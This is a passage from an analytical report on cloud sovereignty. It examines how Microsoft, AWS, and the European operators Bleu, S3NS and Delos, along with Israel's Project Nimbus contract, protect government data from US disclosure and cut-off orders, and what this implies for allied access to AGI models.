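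Microsoft points to its record in court, which includes four lawsuits against the Obama administration. That record shows the company is willing to sue, but it is weaker evidence that Microsoft would win, because American judges tend to defer more to the president on sanctions and national security than to a prosecutor seeking emails. Congress could also change the law after a win, as it did after Microsoft won the Dublin case on appeal.

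### If Microsoft lost in court

Under Microsoft's April 2025 plan, European partners would keep services running if a court required the company to suspend them. Microsoft said it would store backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give the partners the legal rights to use it. Granting the rights in advance matters as much as storing the code, because a company under a cut-off order might no longer be free to license anything. Microsoft said it was already making such arrangements for Bleu and Delos, the French and German companies that run its software in their own clouds, and would pursue them for its ordinary European data centres.

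Microsoft later described a somewhat different plan in its 2025 overview of the commitments. If a non-European government legally restricted Microsoft from serving public bodies or highly regulated firms, and it stopped serving them as a result, they could move to a European-operated fallback cloud, with Delos as the partner. This is broader than the April plan in one respect, because it does not depend on a court ruling and so could cover a sanction that Microsoft obeyed at once. But customers would have to move their systems, whereas under the April plan a partner might have taken over the service where it was.

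Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel wrote in April 2026 that the Delos partnership had begun. Their report does not mention the Swiss copy of the code or any rehearsal of a move. A real move would be hard to do quickly, because the fallback cloud would need spare machines for many customers at once, and those customers would need to get their data out of a service that was shutting down or have recent copies elsewhere.

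The partner would also need engineers who understood the code, and would have to fix new security flaws without Microsoft's help. US export controls can apply to American software abroad, so Washington could also try to forbid the partner from using the copy. Whether that worked would depend on how much the partner needed American customers, banks or suppliers, and on whether its own government was willing to protect it.

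In an AGI project, the nearest equivalent to the Swiss repository would be a copy of the model weights stored in an allied country. An ally that negotiated for a copy would also need the right to run the model, enough computing power to do so, and staff who had practised running it before any dispute began.

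## The AWS European Sovereign Cloud

Amazon built a second cloud for Europe, whereas Microsoft made promises about its existing European data centres. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in the German state of Brandenburg on 15 January 2026, with its own staff, accounts and control software. This gives customers more local control than Microsoft's EU Data Boundary does. But Amazon still owns all of it, so a customer's protection from a US order depends partly on what the German managers could do if Amazon told them to comply.

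### What Amazon built

Amazon plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in the German part of the service (Amazon, 2026). The sum covers the period to 2040, according to Fröhlich and Söldner's *AWS Sovereign Cloud*. Smaller sites in Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal are to follow.

AWS accounts do not carry over to the sovereign cloud, so existing customers have to open new ones. The sovereign cloud has its own billing, its own system for managing users and permissions, and its own servers for looking up web addresses. A ministry no longer depends on machines in Virginia to change a permission there. Customers can also keep the metadata they create, such as the list of who may open which file, in the EU.

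The separation seems to be real. InfoQ's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud amid Questions about U.S. Legal Jurisdiction* quotes a forum post by an AWS engineer in the United States who could see nothing inside the sovereign cloud, even in a service that their own team develops. To fix a fault there, the team has to talk a colleague in Europe through it. The post is only one person's account, but it also reports that problems that normally take a day or two to fix can take a month, a drawback that someone promoting the service would have left out.

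The sovereign cloud opened with more than 90 services. AWS's global cloud had more than 240 in June 2025, when Amazon was still promising European customers "the same service portfolio". AWS has added services since the launch, but its FAQ gives no newer total. Amazon Quick, the company's AI assistant for office work, was not on the sovereign cloud's list of services in September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Amazon Quick is now available on desktop*).

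### Who governs it

AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a German parent company, AWS European Sovereign Cloud GmbH, and three German subsidiaries that employ the operating staff, own the data centres, and hold the digital certificates that prove the service's identity. The staff must live and work in the EU, and AWS is gradually moving to a workforce of only EU citizens.

Two managing directors, both EU citizens living in the EU, head the German parent. Stéphane Israël, who used to run the rocket company Arianespace, is in charge of operations. Stefan Hoechbauer oversees governance and compliance while also running AWS's sales in Germany and Central Europe. Amazon chooses the managers, and in June 2025 it had named Kathrin Renz as the first managing director. The change may have had ordinary reasons.

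The European Sovereign Cloud also has an advisory board. In June 2025, Amazon planned for four members, at least one from outside the company. At launch the board had five. The two independent members are Philippe Lavigne, a retired French general and former NATO commander, and Sinéad McSweeney, a former Twitter executive. The other three are AWS's head of public policy for the region, the director of one of its monitoring services, and an Amazon lawyer. Outsiders have a larger share of the seats than Amazon first promised, but its employees can still outvote them. AWS says the board's job is to provide expertise and accountability, and has not announced any power to block decisions.

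AWS stresses that the managers and the board must act in the interest of the German company, but that duty is weaker than it sounds. The shareholders of a GmbH, the German form of limited company, can give its managing directors binding instructions and dismiss them at any time. When a GmbH has a single owner, German courts largely treat the company's interest as the owner's, as long as the owner obeys the law and leaves the company able to pay its creditors. The duty could stop Israël and Hoechbauer from emptying the company's accounts on Amazon's instructions. It probably would not let them keep the service open for customers if Amazon wanted to close it, since an owner may wind up a solvent company. The board also could not rely on its founding rules, because a sole owner can rewrite them.

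The managers also owe this duty to their company, not to its customers. Customers in the EU sign their contracts with a different Amazon subsidiary, in Luxembourg. The contract includes promises about data residency, governance and independent operation. If Amazon broke them, a ministry could sue the Luxembourg company, but it could not make the German managers do anything.

Amazon has accepted less control in China, where two independent Chinese companies run the AWS regions, whereas AWS runs the European sovereign cloud itself, as cloudonaut's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (EUSC)* also notes. Chinese law left Amazon little choice. European governments have so far not imposed a similar condition on AWS, although some European firms run American cloud software.

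### Could European staff refuse an American order?

One forum user quoted by InfoQ suggested that Amazon could tell the US government that its European employees had refused to hand over data because doing so would break EU law. Others replied that AWS could disguise the order to hand over data, or send American employees to Europe to carry it out. The idea is worth testing because there is little point in requiring European managers and staff unless they could sometimes refuse such orders.

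If an American court ordered Amazon to produce a German ministry's files, Israël and Hoechbauer, like the managers of any German subsidiary, could lawfully refuse where the GDPR forbade the transfer, and so could the engineers below them. They would have an even stronger reason to refuse if the order came from an intelligence agency, because German criminal law punishes people who gather information against Germany for a foreign secret service, including an ally's. Amazon could dismiss the managers, but their successors would face the same law.

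Amazon would then be in legal difficulty in the United States. American courts accept inability to comply as a defence to contempt, but usually not if the company caused it, and a judge might find that Amazon caused it by designing the structure. The court could then impose fines that grow until Amazon finds a way to comply. A refusal would still gain time, and it would make the German government more likely to hear about an order that might otherwise have stayed secret. But the staff can refuse an order only if they understand what they are being asked to do, and an engineer who receives a routine-looking update from the United States has no reason to refuse it.

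Refusing a cut-off order would be much harder. No general European law obliges a cloud company to keep serving a customer. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, mainly those on Cuba and Iran, but it would not cover a new measure against an allied government unless the EU added it. The managers might therefore have to follow an instruction to close a ministry's account even if doing so breached the ministry's contract.

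AWS's FAQ correctly states that executive actions cannot contradict laws passed by Congress, such as the CLOUD Act. This limit does not protect against sanctions, because a 1977 act of Congress gives the president broad power to impose them.

The German state might be able to do what the managers could not. In April 2022 it put Gazprom Germania, a German subsidiary of the Russian gas company, under a public trustee who took over the owner's voting rights. A government willing to do the same to an American company would have the data centres, the staff and a copy of the source code within reach. It would need a legal basis, and the move would cause a serious dispute with an ally. Even so, this option may be worth more to Germany than the managers' duty to their company. A customer in Portugal would have to hope that the German government acted on its behalf.

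### The barrier to reading customers' data

AWS staff cannot hand over customers' data if they have no way to read it. AWS rents out virtual servers, several of which may share one physical machine. In older designs, an administrator who logged in to the software that divides up the machine could in principle read customers' data in memory. AWS's Nitro system removes that login. Separate cards handle storage and networking, a stripped-down program divides up the processor and memory, and administrators can send only a fixed set of commands, none of which reads customers' data. The sovereign cloud is the first AWS region in which all virtual servers run on Nitro.

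NCC Group, a security consultancy that AWS hired, reviewed the architecture of AWS's Nitro machines and found that it gives nobody at AWS a way to access customers' content on them. AWS has also put this restriction in its service terms. The review is good evidence about the design that NCC Group examined, but AWS keeps updating the software, and a US agency could try to compel a change. Amazon says its teams in Germany and Ireland help develop Nitro, so European engineers might notice such a change.

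The barrier covers only part of the service. AWS says operators have no access to "many" of its core systems, including its virtual servers and its key-management service. It also says only operators in the EU can access customers' content and metadata, which implies that those operators can access some of it. An American disclosure order would concern the data they can access.

### How long it could run alone

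Amazon says the sovereign cloud could operate "indefinitely" if it lost communication with the rest of the world. Authorised staff living in the EU have access to a copy of the source code so that they can maintain the cloud. Amazon mentioned no conditions on this access in June 2025, but its launch announcement says staff have it "in exceptional cases" and does not explain who decides which cases are exceptional.

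The claim is plausible for a short disconnection, such as a cut cable. Over a longer period, the staff would have to find and fix faults in more than 90 services, many of them written by colleagues they could no longer ask. Some repairs may take a month even with those colleagues' help, so "indefinitely" seems optimistic, though the service might well last for months alone. Machines also wear out, and many of the replacement chips would be American designs subject to US export controls.

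If Amazon were ordered to cut off the service, the employees who hold the backup copy of its code would have to defy their employer to keep the service running, because they work for a company that Amazon owns. Microsoft's plan would instead give independent European partners the legal right to use its backup code.

Auditors have checked less of this than the sales material suggests. NCC Group's review covered access to data but not continuity. AWS wrote its own sovereignty criteria, the Sovereign Reference Framework, which cover governance, operational control, data residency and technical isolation. The launch announcement calls the framework independently validated and offers customers an auditor's report, but the FAQ says the audit is still under way. Neither document describes a trial in which the European staff ran the service for a long period and repaired a serious fault without help.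 A government considering the service should ask for the results of such a trial, though even a good result would show only that the staff could run the service alone, not that Amazon would let them.

### The AI models it offers

The sovereign cloud's AI catalogue is modest. At a summit in Hamburg in May 2026, AWS announced plans to add its own Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) from Mistral and OpenAI. The first open-weight models to arrive were three versions of Google's Gemma 4 in September, according to *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* (최, 2026). The largest of them runs in the Brandenburg region, according to AWS's documentation for the model, *Gemma 4 31B*.

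AWS promises stricter data residency for these models than Microsoft does for Copilot. All inference for Gemma stays in Brandenburg, and the sovereign cloud has no option to send requests to other regions when demand is high. AWS says that its operators cannot see the requests or the answers, and that by default it does not keep them, though it may retain some data for certain models to detect abuse.

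The sovereign cloud appears to lack the strongest American models. AWS's *Claude Opus 5* lists the regions that offer this model, which Anthropic released in July 2026. The list includes Frankfurt, Paris and other ordinary European regions, and the AWS regions reserved for US government work, but not the sovereign cloud.

In November 2025, AWS began offering a version of Claude in a region built for secret US government work (*Amazon Bedrock is now available*, 2025), so isolation alone does not explain the gap. A shortage of suitable chips in Brandenburg might be part of the reason, or Anthropic may not want to place its weights there. European customers get the strictest protection for models such as Gemma, which they could have downloaded and run without Amazon.

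This may change. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) says that customers can now run Claude in their own data centres on equipment called AI Factories, which sovereign-cloud customers may also order. The customer would supply the space and electricity, but AWS would still operate the equipment, according to EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026). A ministry that hosted Claude this way would therefore still depend on Amazon to keep it running.

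An ally's minimum terms for an AGI project would therefore have to specify which models the ally gets and how soon after American agencies it gets them.

### Australia's Top Secret Cloud

Australia has accepted an American supplier for its most secret data. In July 2024 its government announced that AWS would build a Top Secret Cloud for Australian intelligence agencies and armed forces, at a cost of at least A$2 billion over ten years. AWS's Australian subsidiary is building three data centres at undisclosed sites, and the service is due to start in 2027. AWS's partner is the Australian Signals Directorate, which intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks.

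The choice makes sense for Australia because it already shares a great deal of intelligence with the United States and Britain, whose agencies also use AWS, and compatible systems make sharing easier. A disclosure order would worry Australia less than it would worry Germany or France, which are outside that group. Australia is also the main customer, so it could set requirements before AWS built anything, whereas a European ministry signs up for a service that Amazon has already designed for everyone.

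Australia could still be cut off. Its agencies would depend on AWS for updates and spare parts, and the government has published little about what would happen if Washington told the company to stop supplying them. The case shows that a close ally will accept this dependence when it trusts the United States and wants to work with it. It is a less useful guide to what terms to ask for, because Australia's terms are mostly secret.

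European buyers have reached different conclusions. AWS says that NATO has approved its services for "NATO Restricted" information in every member state (Stanciuc, 2026, *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work*). That is the lowest of the alliance's four classification levels. Two months earlier, the aircraft maker Airbus had decided to move 70 critical applications from AWS to the French company Scaleway to shield sensitive data from American law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Airbus moves critical apps off AWS to a French cloud*).

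### Sovereignty as a product

Some critics object to buying sovereignty from an American company at all. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* argues that the suppliers are turning sovereignty, a disputed political value, into a product, and may end up defining it on their own terms. It compares them with the American and British oil companies that won exclusive rights to land in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Governments expected those contracts to bring modernisation and growth, but gave up some control over their own territory. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies extracted a resource, while the AI companies say they are supplying one.

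The consultant Sam Newman, quoted by InfoQ, makes the complaint more bluntly. He suspects that customers are paying extra to appear to be doing something about an erratic American government.

AWS replies that it is responding to what customers ask for. Mustafa Isik, its chief technologist for sovereign cloud, argues in sponsored material, Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), that digital sovereignty means different things to different organisations. AWS says it drew its criteria from conversations with thousands of customers, partners and regulators. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, also contributed to the design. The agency's president, Claudia Plattner, wants both to strengthen European suppliers and to adapt foreign products. She said at the launch that the agency would monitor how AWS implemented the security and sovereignty features.

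The reply is partly fair. The separate accounts, local staff and Nitro barrier are real improvements, and a customer worried mainly about losing its connection or about administrators looking at its data may reasonably pay for them. But AWS also calls its ordinary cloud "sovereign-by-design", which leaves "sovereign" with little meaning. Its framework also supports the critics' main point, because AWS wrote the criteria that its auditor checks. A government most concerned about American orders would need to write its own criteria, including what happens when the parent company tells the subsidiary to stop service.

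## American cloud software run by European companies: Bleu, S3NS and Delos

Microsoft tried a strict form of local control in Germany about ten years before Amazon opened its sovereign cloud there. In November 2015, while still contesting the warrant for the Dublin emails, it announced Microsoft Cloud Deutschland, a separate cloud with data centres in Frankfurt and Magdeburg. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, would act as trustee for the customers' data.

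As trustee, T-Systems decided who could access the data. Microsoft supplied the software and did the routine work that didn't expose customer data. When a repair required access to customer data, T-Systems or the customer had to approve the Microsoft engineer's request. T-Systems then opened access for a limited time and supervised the session. It owed these duties to the customer under German law. If an American judge had ordered Microsoft to produce a customer's files, Microsoft could have answered that it had no legal right or technical means to retrieve them.

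Few customers wanted the service. It cost more than Microsoft's ordinary European cloud, new features arrived late or not at all, and its isolation made it awkward for customers to work with anyone on the global version. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in August 2018, saying that customers' needs had changed and that the isolation made those needs harder to meet. It opened ordinary data centres in Germany the next year and shut the trustee cloud in October 2021.

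No American court appears to have tested the arrangement, so whether it would withstand a disclosure order is a matter of opinion. It did not guarantee continuity of service. T-Systems could keep Microsoft's engineers away from the data, but it had no right to keep running the software once Microsoft lost interest, so the customers had to move.

### Who owns and runs the three clouds

Europeans do more of the work in three newer clouds. A European company runs the whole of each service, while Microsoft or Google licenses the software and supplies updates.

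Bleu belongs to the French telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini. When the European Commission reviewed the venture under merger rules, it recorded that each company would own 50% of the capital and voting rights. Microsoft would license its Azure technology to Bleu, which would sell only to French organisations that the state designates as operators of vital importance or of essential services. According to Orange Business, Bleu was created in January 2024 and its products include Microsoft 365.

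Bleu went on general sale in October 2026 with several dozen services and expected to have about a hundred by the end of the year (Clapaud, 2026, *Le cloud Bleu est là*). It has been slower to obtain SecNumCloud, the French state's security qualification for clouds. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* gave the first half of 2026 as the expected date, but on 19 October LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance* (2026) still called Bleu's service the "future" trusted cloud. It is unclear whether Bleu has qualified since. The business arm of Orange, one of Bleu's owners, began moving 70% of its own IT to Bleu before the qualification but planned to keep its most sensitive work on its own private cloud, according to Converge Digest.

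S3NS is a joint venture between Google and the French defence and electronics group Thales, which is the majority shareholder (Patience, *S3NS & Sovereignty*, 2026). It runs Google's software and employs about 200 people in France. Google Cloud says it will also work with Thales on a new sovereign cloud in Germany.

S3NS has the clearest official status of the three. On 17 December 2025, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, qualified S3NS's cloud for three years. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) certifies that the cloud protects customers from non-European law. The qualification covers more than twenty services, which provide rented servers and the tools for building applications on them.

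Delos is a subsidiary of the German software company SAP and offers Azure and Microsoft 365 to German public bodies. It exists partly because Microsoft was ending support for the versions of Office that ministries run on their own machines. Federal spending on Microsoft rose from €74 million in 2017 to €198 million in 2023, according to opposition members' questions reprinted in the Bundesregierung's *Microsoft und die Bundesverwaltung*.

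Delos Cloud (2024) said it aimed to offer, from 2025, a cloud that fully met the requirements of the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. By mid-2026 it had pilot customers, including the Stuttgart state theatre, and 15 partner companies, according to BTW Media's *Delos Cloud GmbH sells hosted capacity*. No BSI approval of the finished service appears to be public.

### SecNumCloud's ownership and control rules

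In August 2026, France made SecNumCloud compulsory for the state's most sensitive data hosted on a private cloud (Boero, 2026, *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire*). The current version of SecNumCloud dates from March 2022, when ANSSI added protections against non-European law to what had been a mostly technical standard.

ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) requires the cloud provider to have its head office and main establishment in the EU. No single shareholder based outside the EU may hold more than 24% of its capital or voting rights, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39%. For shares traded on a stock exchange, the limits count only stakes large enough that French law requires investors to declare them, so an American pension fund with a few Orange shares doesn't count.

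Non-European shareholders also cannot have a veto or appoint most members of the provider's governing bodies. Without this rule, a company could own very little of a provider and still direct it by contract.

A separate rule covers suppliers, even those that own no part of the provider. If the provider uses a non-European company's services, that company must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data or technical records about them, such as logs, certificates and lists of administrators. The provider must store and process everything in the EU and administer the service from there. Staff elsewhere may help customers with problems only if the provider controls and supervises their access from inside the EU.

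These rules rest on a fairly pessimistic view of encryption. ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, testified under oath on 30 April 2026 to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence that encryption does not keep data from the provider, because the cloud needs the key to process it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). He considers confidential computing neither reliable enough nor widely enough applicable to remove the need to trust the provider. SecNumCloud therefore requires a European provider, because it relies on the provider to protect customers from everyone else and doesn't try to protect them from the provider itself.

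This seems to be a much better defence against a disclosure order than anything Amazon or Microsoft offers in its own cloud. Suppose the prosecutor in Virginia serves Google with a warrant for files that a French hospital keeps with S3NS. Google has only a minority stake, so it cannot instruct S3NS to hand over the files, and it has no login to take them itself. The files should therefore be outside Google's control under either American test. Amazon would have a much weaker case because it owns its German companies.

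The prosecutor might instead demand the data from the European company. Thales, Orange, Capgemini and SAP all do business in the United States, and the Ontario judge's order against OVHcloud shows that a court may treat local business as a reason to demand data held in France. An American court would find it harder to order one of these companies to comply than to order Google, because it would need to connect the case to the company's American business. The company could also rely on the French laws that OVHcloud invoked, or their German equivalents. But SecNumCloud doesn't prohibit providers from selling to Americans. It does require them to give customers, on request, their assessment of the risk that non-EU law applies to the customers' data, and a government should probably ask for it.

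Germany has not adopted a certification of this kind, and its cybersecurity agency prefers scales with several levels of control. Strubel told the inquiry that scores are useful for measuring dependence but unsuitable for this risk, because foreign law either applies to a provider or doesn't. A cloud could therefore score well overall and still be completely exposed to foreign law.

### How an update gets in

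Even with no login, Google could in principle reach customers' data through the software it sends. S3NS has published the most about how it guards against this. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes two copies of the cloud, one of which contains no customer data and is where S3NS quarantines Google's updates. Automated tools take apart each compiled update, check it against security criteria and compare its behaviour with the previous version's. S3NS then decides whether to install it for customers.

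Google has also given S3NS access to the source code, which is unusual. Strubel said that the French teams analyse the code systematically. He added, with some irony, that S3NS scrutinises Google's updates far more closely than French ministries do the Microsoft updates they install almost automatically on their own computers.

S3NS updates about five million system components a year, or nearly 14,000 a day, so a company of 200 people has to leave nearly all the checking to machines. Comparing behaviour should catch an update that starts sending files to an unknown address. It would be much more likely to miss a small weakness that looks like an ordinary programming mistake, which is presumably what a competent intelligence agency would insert. Strubel conceded that reading code does not reveal every vulnerability. Still, the agency would have to get its change past inspectors who don't work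 for the company under the order, whereas the European inspectors in Amazon's sovereign cloud work for Amazon.

Bleu and Delos have published less about their checks. adesso, a consultancy that works with Delos, says Delos runs its operations physically apart from Microsoft's and controls the telemetry, the automatic reports that software sends about its use. Neither measure would stop a harmful update, so a government considering either cloud should ask whether the operator's engineers can read the source code and how often they have rejected an update.

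### What happens when the updates stop

At the hearing, Strubel argued that foreign authorities would have no kill switch for a qualified cloud, because the European company runs the service from day to day and the American supplier cannot switch it off. But a long interruption of updates would be a major problem for any cloud, he said, because security deteriorates quickly.

SecNumCloud requires a provider that uses a non-European supplier to retain continuous "operating autonomy", which ANSSI defines as the ability to keep the service running with the provider's own skills or with services available from at least two other companies. The clause doesn't specify how long the provider must be able to do this. No third company sells fixes for Google's proprietary code, so S3NS has to rely on its own engineers and the source code they can read for its autonomy.

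Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked Strubel how long a service could run without updates, but he gave no figure. None of the three companies appears to have published a figure based on a trial, without which any estimate would be a guess.

On the first day of a cutoff, probably nothing would change for users, because the machines, the accounts and the staff are all in Europe. Then new security flaws would accumulate. Researchers and companies publish about 50,000 a year across all software, by Strubel's count, and attackers exploit some of them on the day they become public. Most would not affect any given cloud. The operator could still download fixes for open-source parts such as Linux, but its engineers would have to write the fixes for Microsoft's and Google's own code.

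Bleu and Delos might be worse off here than S3NS because they run Windows and Office products that much of the world also uses. Attackers routinely study Microsoft's published patches to find the flaws they fix, and Bleu and Delos could not lawfully get the patches that Microsoft's other customers would install. An operator could shut down its most exposed services and cut connections to the internet, which would make the data safer but harder for the people who need it to reach. Later, replacement hardware would probably run short, and newer applications would probably stop working with the old cloud.

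Chatelain said a new service takes six months to qualify. If that is right, a government could not count on a qualified replacement unless someone had started building one well before the dispute.

In November 2025 Delos Cloud (2025) announced two agreements for emergencies, one with Bleu for extensive crises in Europe and one with Microsoft in case sanctions restrict Microsoft's services. Under the first, French and German technical teams would help each other during cyberattacks or military conflict, according to Techzine's *SAP strengthens European digital resilience with cloud alliances*. This is sensible for those emergencies, but it would do much less if Washington stopped Microsoft from supplying Europe, because both partners would lose their updates at the same time. The second agreement addresses that danger more directly, and its value depends largely on whether Delos could use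 the backup of Microsoft's code in Switzerland.

How much protection these clouds give therefore depends on how broad the American order is. Suppose Washington sanctioned one French ministry that uses S3NS and told Google to stop serving it. The ministry could keep working, because its contract is with S3NS rather than Google. To cut the ministry off, Washington would have to make Google stop supporting S3NS and all its other customers, or threaten Thales with the loss of its American business. Both are possible, but they are much bigger steps than closing an account and would immediately bring the French government into the dispute.

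The design helps very little against a broad embargo. Strubel said that nobody has an answer to a general loss of American or Chinese technology, and that Europe's position would quickly become untenable if it lost its updates. He said this also applies to the clouds that French companies present as fully their own, because they contain American components. He rejected the argument that an alliance makes precautions unnecessary, because these choices commit a country for 20 or 30 years and no one can promise that today's alliances will last that long.

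### American AI models in these clouds

The European operators got office software and servers well before they got AI. In March 2026, according to Patience, S3NS still had the foundations of Vertex AI on its plan for the next 18 months. Vertex AI is Google's platform for building and running AI applications, and Google's ordinary customers had been using it since 2021. In October 2026 the American data company Snowflake announced that it intended to host its AI service, Cortex, on Bleu, according to LeMagIT, which did not report a launch.

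The best-known plan is OpenAI for Germany, which SAP and OpenAI announced in September 2025. It would give German public employees access to OpenAI's models through Delos, with a launch due in 2026. SAP said it would expand Delos's equipment to 4,000 AI chips for this and other work. It is not clear whether the service has started, and the companies did not say who would hold the model weights. If OpenAI placed them on Delos's machines, officials could keep using the model during a dispute. If Delos passed requests to servers that OpenAI or Microsoft controlled, a cut-off order would end the service within minutes, even if the rest of the cloud was under German control.

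Google has gone further with an air-gapped version of its Distributed Cloud, which runs on machines at a site the customer chooses and has no connection to the internet or to Google. Google made its Gemini models generally available on this version in August 2025, and Singapore's government technology agency was among the early users. Customers can use Gemini without any data leaving the site, so Google would have none of that data to hand over if it were served with a disclosure order.

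The weights must also be on those machines for the model to run. Google uses encryption and protected areas of the chips to stop customers from copying the weights, and the same techniques keep the customer's questions private. The customer therefore physically has the model but cannot inspect it, alter it freely or move it to other hardware. After a cut-off, the installed version might well keep answering questions for a long time, if its licence did not need renewing and the machines kept working. The customer would not receive new versions, and Washington could also require an export licence for them.

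Nobody seems to have measured systematically how far such models lag behind the public ones. Even American intelligence agencies had to wait until May 2024, 14 months after the public release of OpenAI's GPT-4, for Microsoft to put it into an isolated cloud for them. The delay may well be shorter now that suppliers have done this several times. But an air-gapped customer still has to wait for its supplier to package each model and then has to install it, and it may need new chips to run it.

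Allies may have no access at all to the most capable models, rather than delayed access. Strubel told the inquiry in April that ANSSI had no access to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to find software flaws had alarmed banks and regulators, and had to judge it from second-hand accounts. Cybersecurity is ANSSI's main job, so it would have had one of the strongest claims to the model of any French body. No arrangement about who operates a data centre would have given it access.

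Suppliers have begun to sell weaker arrangements as "sovereign" too. In July 2026 Microsoft and the French AI company Mistral advertised a wider partnership, with a disconnected mode, as "sovereign" AI. Belfiore (2026), in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue*, found that it did not meet ANSSI's definition. A disconnected machine may protect a particular ministry well, but buyers cannot assume from the word "sovereign" that anyone has checked the ownership and control rules behind it.

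An ally with a copy of an AGI project's weights could run the model alone and still be unable to fix a dangerous fault in it, a difficulty S3NS does not have. Engineers can repair ordinary software with a small correction, but changing an AI model's behaviour, as Strubel noted, means training it again, with uncertain results. To fix the fault, the ally would need the training methods, a great deal of computing power and people who had done such work before, and the source code of the surrounding cloud would not replace these.

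Strubel's comparison with mobile networks may be the more useful one for a government drawing up terms. France accepts foreign software in a qualified cloud because the supplier can stay out of the system after delivering it. A 5G supplier has to intervene directly in the running network, so ANSSI concluded that France had to exclude some suppliers. If an AGI project delivered finished models, an allied company could perhaps run them much as S3NS runs Google's software. If the developers had to keep monitoring and retraining the model while an ally used it, the ally would need terms governing what they did inside the running system.

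## Israel's Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon

Israel wrote its own terms for cloud services and had suppliers compete for a contract on those terms, whereas European governments mostly choose among sovereign clouds that suppliers designed. In 2021 Google and Amazon won the contract, Project Nimbus, worth $1.2 billion, to supply cloud and AI services to Israel's ministries, security agencies and armed forces for an initial seven years. According to leaked documents, the companies agreed not to restrict how Israel uses the services, and to warn Israel secretly if a foreign court made them hand over its data.

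The Guardian obtained the documents and investigated them with the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. They published their findings in October 2025. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which reprints the +972 article, describes Finance Ministry papers, including a finalised version of the contract, and interviews with people who knew about the negotiations. The Israeli government says the agreements are confidential, so outsiders cannot check most of the terms against the full text.

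### No restrictions

The data residency term is the clearest. When the Finance Ministry announced the contract in 2021, it said the companies would build local cloud sites to keep information within Israel's borders. Google opened its Israeli data centres in 2022 and Amazon followed in 2023.

Israeli officials also worried that a foreign court might order the companies to stop providing the service, or that the companies might stop on their own under pressure from employees or shareholders. They were especially concerned that activists would sue in Europe, where some laws require companies to address human rights abuses linked to their products. One document describes the fear that a supplier would "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to it.

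According to leaked documents, the contract forbids Google and Amazon to suspend or restrict Israel's use of their cloud services, even if Israel breaches their usual terms of service or the companies later change their policies. A company that did so would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties, though the reporting gives no amounts. Israeli officials had said publicly in May 2021, long before the leak, that the tender rules prevented the companies from boycotting the project.

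The remaining limits on use are Israel's own. According to a Finance Ministry analysis, the government may use any service as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The companies' ordinary policies forbid customers to violate other people's legal rights or cause serious harm, but in a memo written several months after the signing, the government noted with satisfaction that the suppliers had agreed to "subordinate" their terms to the contract.

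The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) had already reported, from other documents, that Nimbus is covered by an adjusted set of policies rather than Google's general terms. Before the award, a Google lawyer had warned colleagues that the contract would be non-negotiable and would favour the government. Google has repeatedly said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to comply with its terms of service. That could be literally true if Google means the adjusted terms, but it would mislead most readers.

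### The payment code

The second unusual term deals with secrecy orders, which can stop a supplier from telling a customer that it has handed over the customer's data. Under the reported clause, the supplier must tell Israel anyway, by sending it a small sum of money. Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* says the payments go to the Finance Ministry, but it relies on the Guardian's account and doesn't independently confirm the clause.

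The contract provides for payments to Israel, called "special compensation", whose amount identifies the country that obtained the data. If an American court made Amazon produce an Israeli agency's files and forbade it to tell anyone, Amazon would pay Israel 1,000 shekels, because the international dialling code for the United States is 1 and zeros are added to make four digits. For Italy, whose code is 39, it would pay 3,900. The payment would be due within 24 hours of transferring the data. If Amazon decided that the secrecy order prevented it from revealing even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels, or about $30,000.

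The code is of limited use to Israel. The payment arrives after the data has been handed over, so Israel could limit the damage or complain, but it could not stop the transfer. Israel could not tell from the payment which files had been handed over or who had asked for them. Even the country would be slightly uncertain, because Canada and the United States share a dialling code.

The arrangement may also be illegal. Lawyers who spoke to the Guardian, including several former US prosecutors, called it highly unusual and said it could breach the companies' duty to keep an American order secret. Several other experts thought it was a clever workaround that might comply with the letter of the law. The sceptics seem to have the better argument, because if both sides have agreed that a payment means an order exists, making the payment looks like notifying Israel of the order.

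A better-known workaround, the warrant canary, is easier to defend. A company regularly publishes a statement that it has received no secret orders, and stops when it receives one. The company can argue that the government may not force it to keep publishing a false statement. That argument would be of little help to Google or Amazon, because they would have to send a new message after receiving the order.

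The Wire reports that the Israeli officials who drafted the clause foresaw that their demands might conflict with US law, in which case a supplier would have to break either the contract or the law.

Amazon replied that it has no processes for getting around its duty to keep binding orders confidential. Google said it was false to imply that it had been involved in illegal activity, and called the idea of it evading its legal obligations "categorically wrong". A spokesperson for Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that Israel makes companies break the law was baseless. The spokesperson said both companies are under "stringent contractual obligations" but refused to discuss them. Neither company answered when asked if it had ever used the code.

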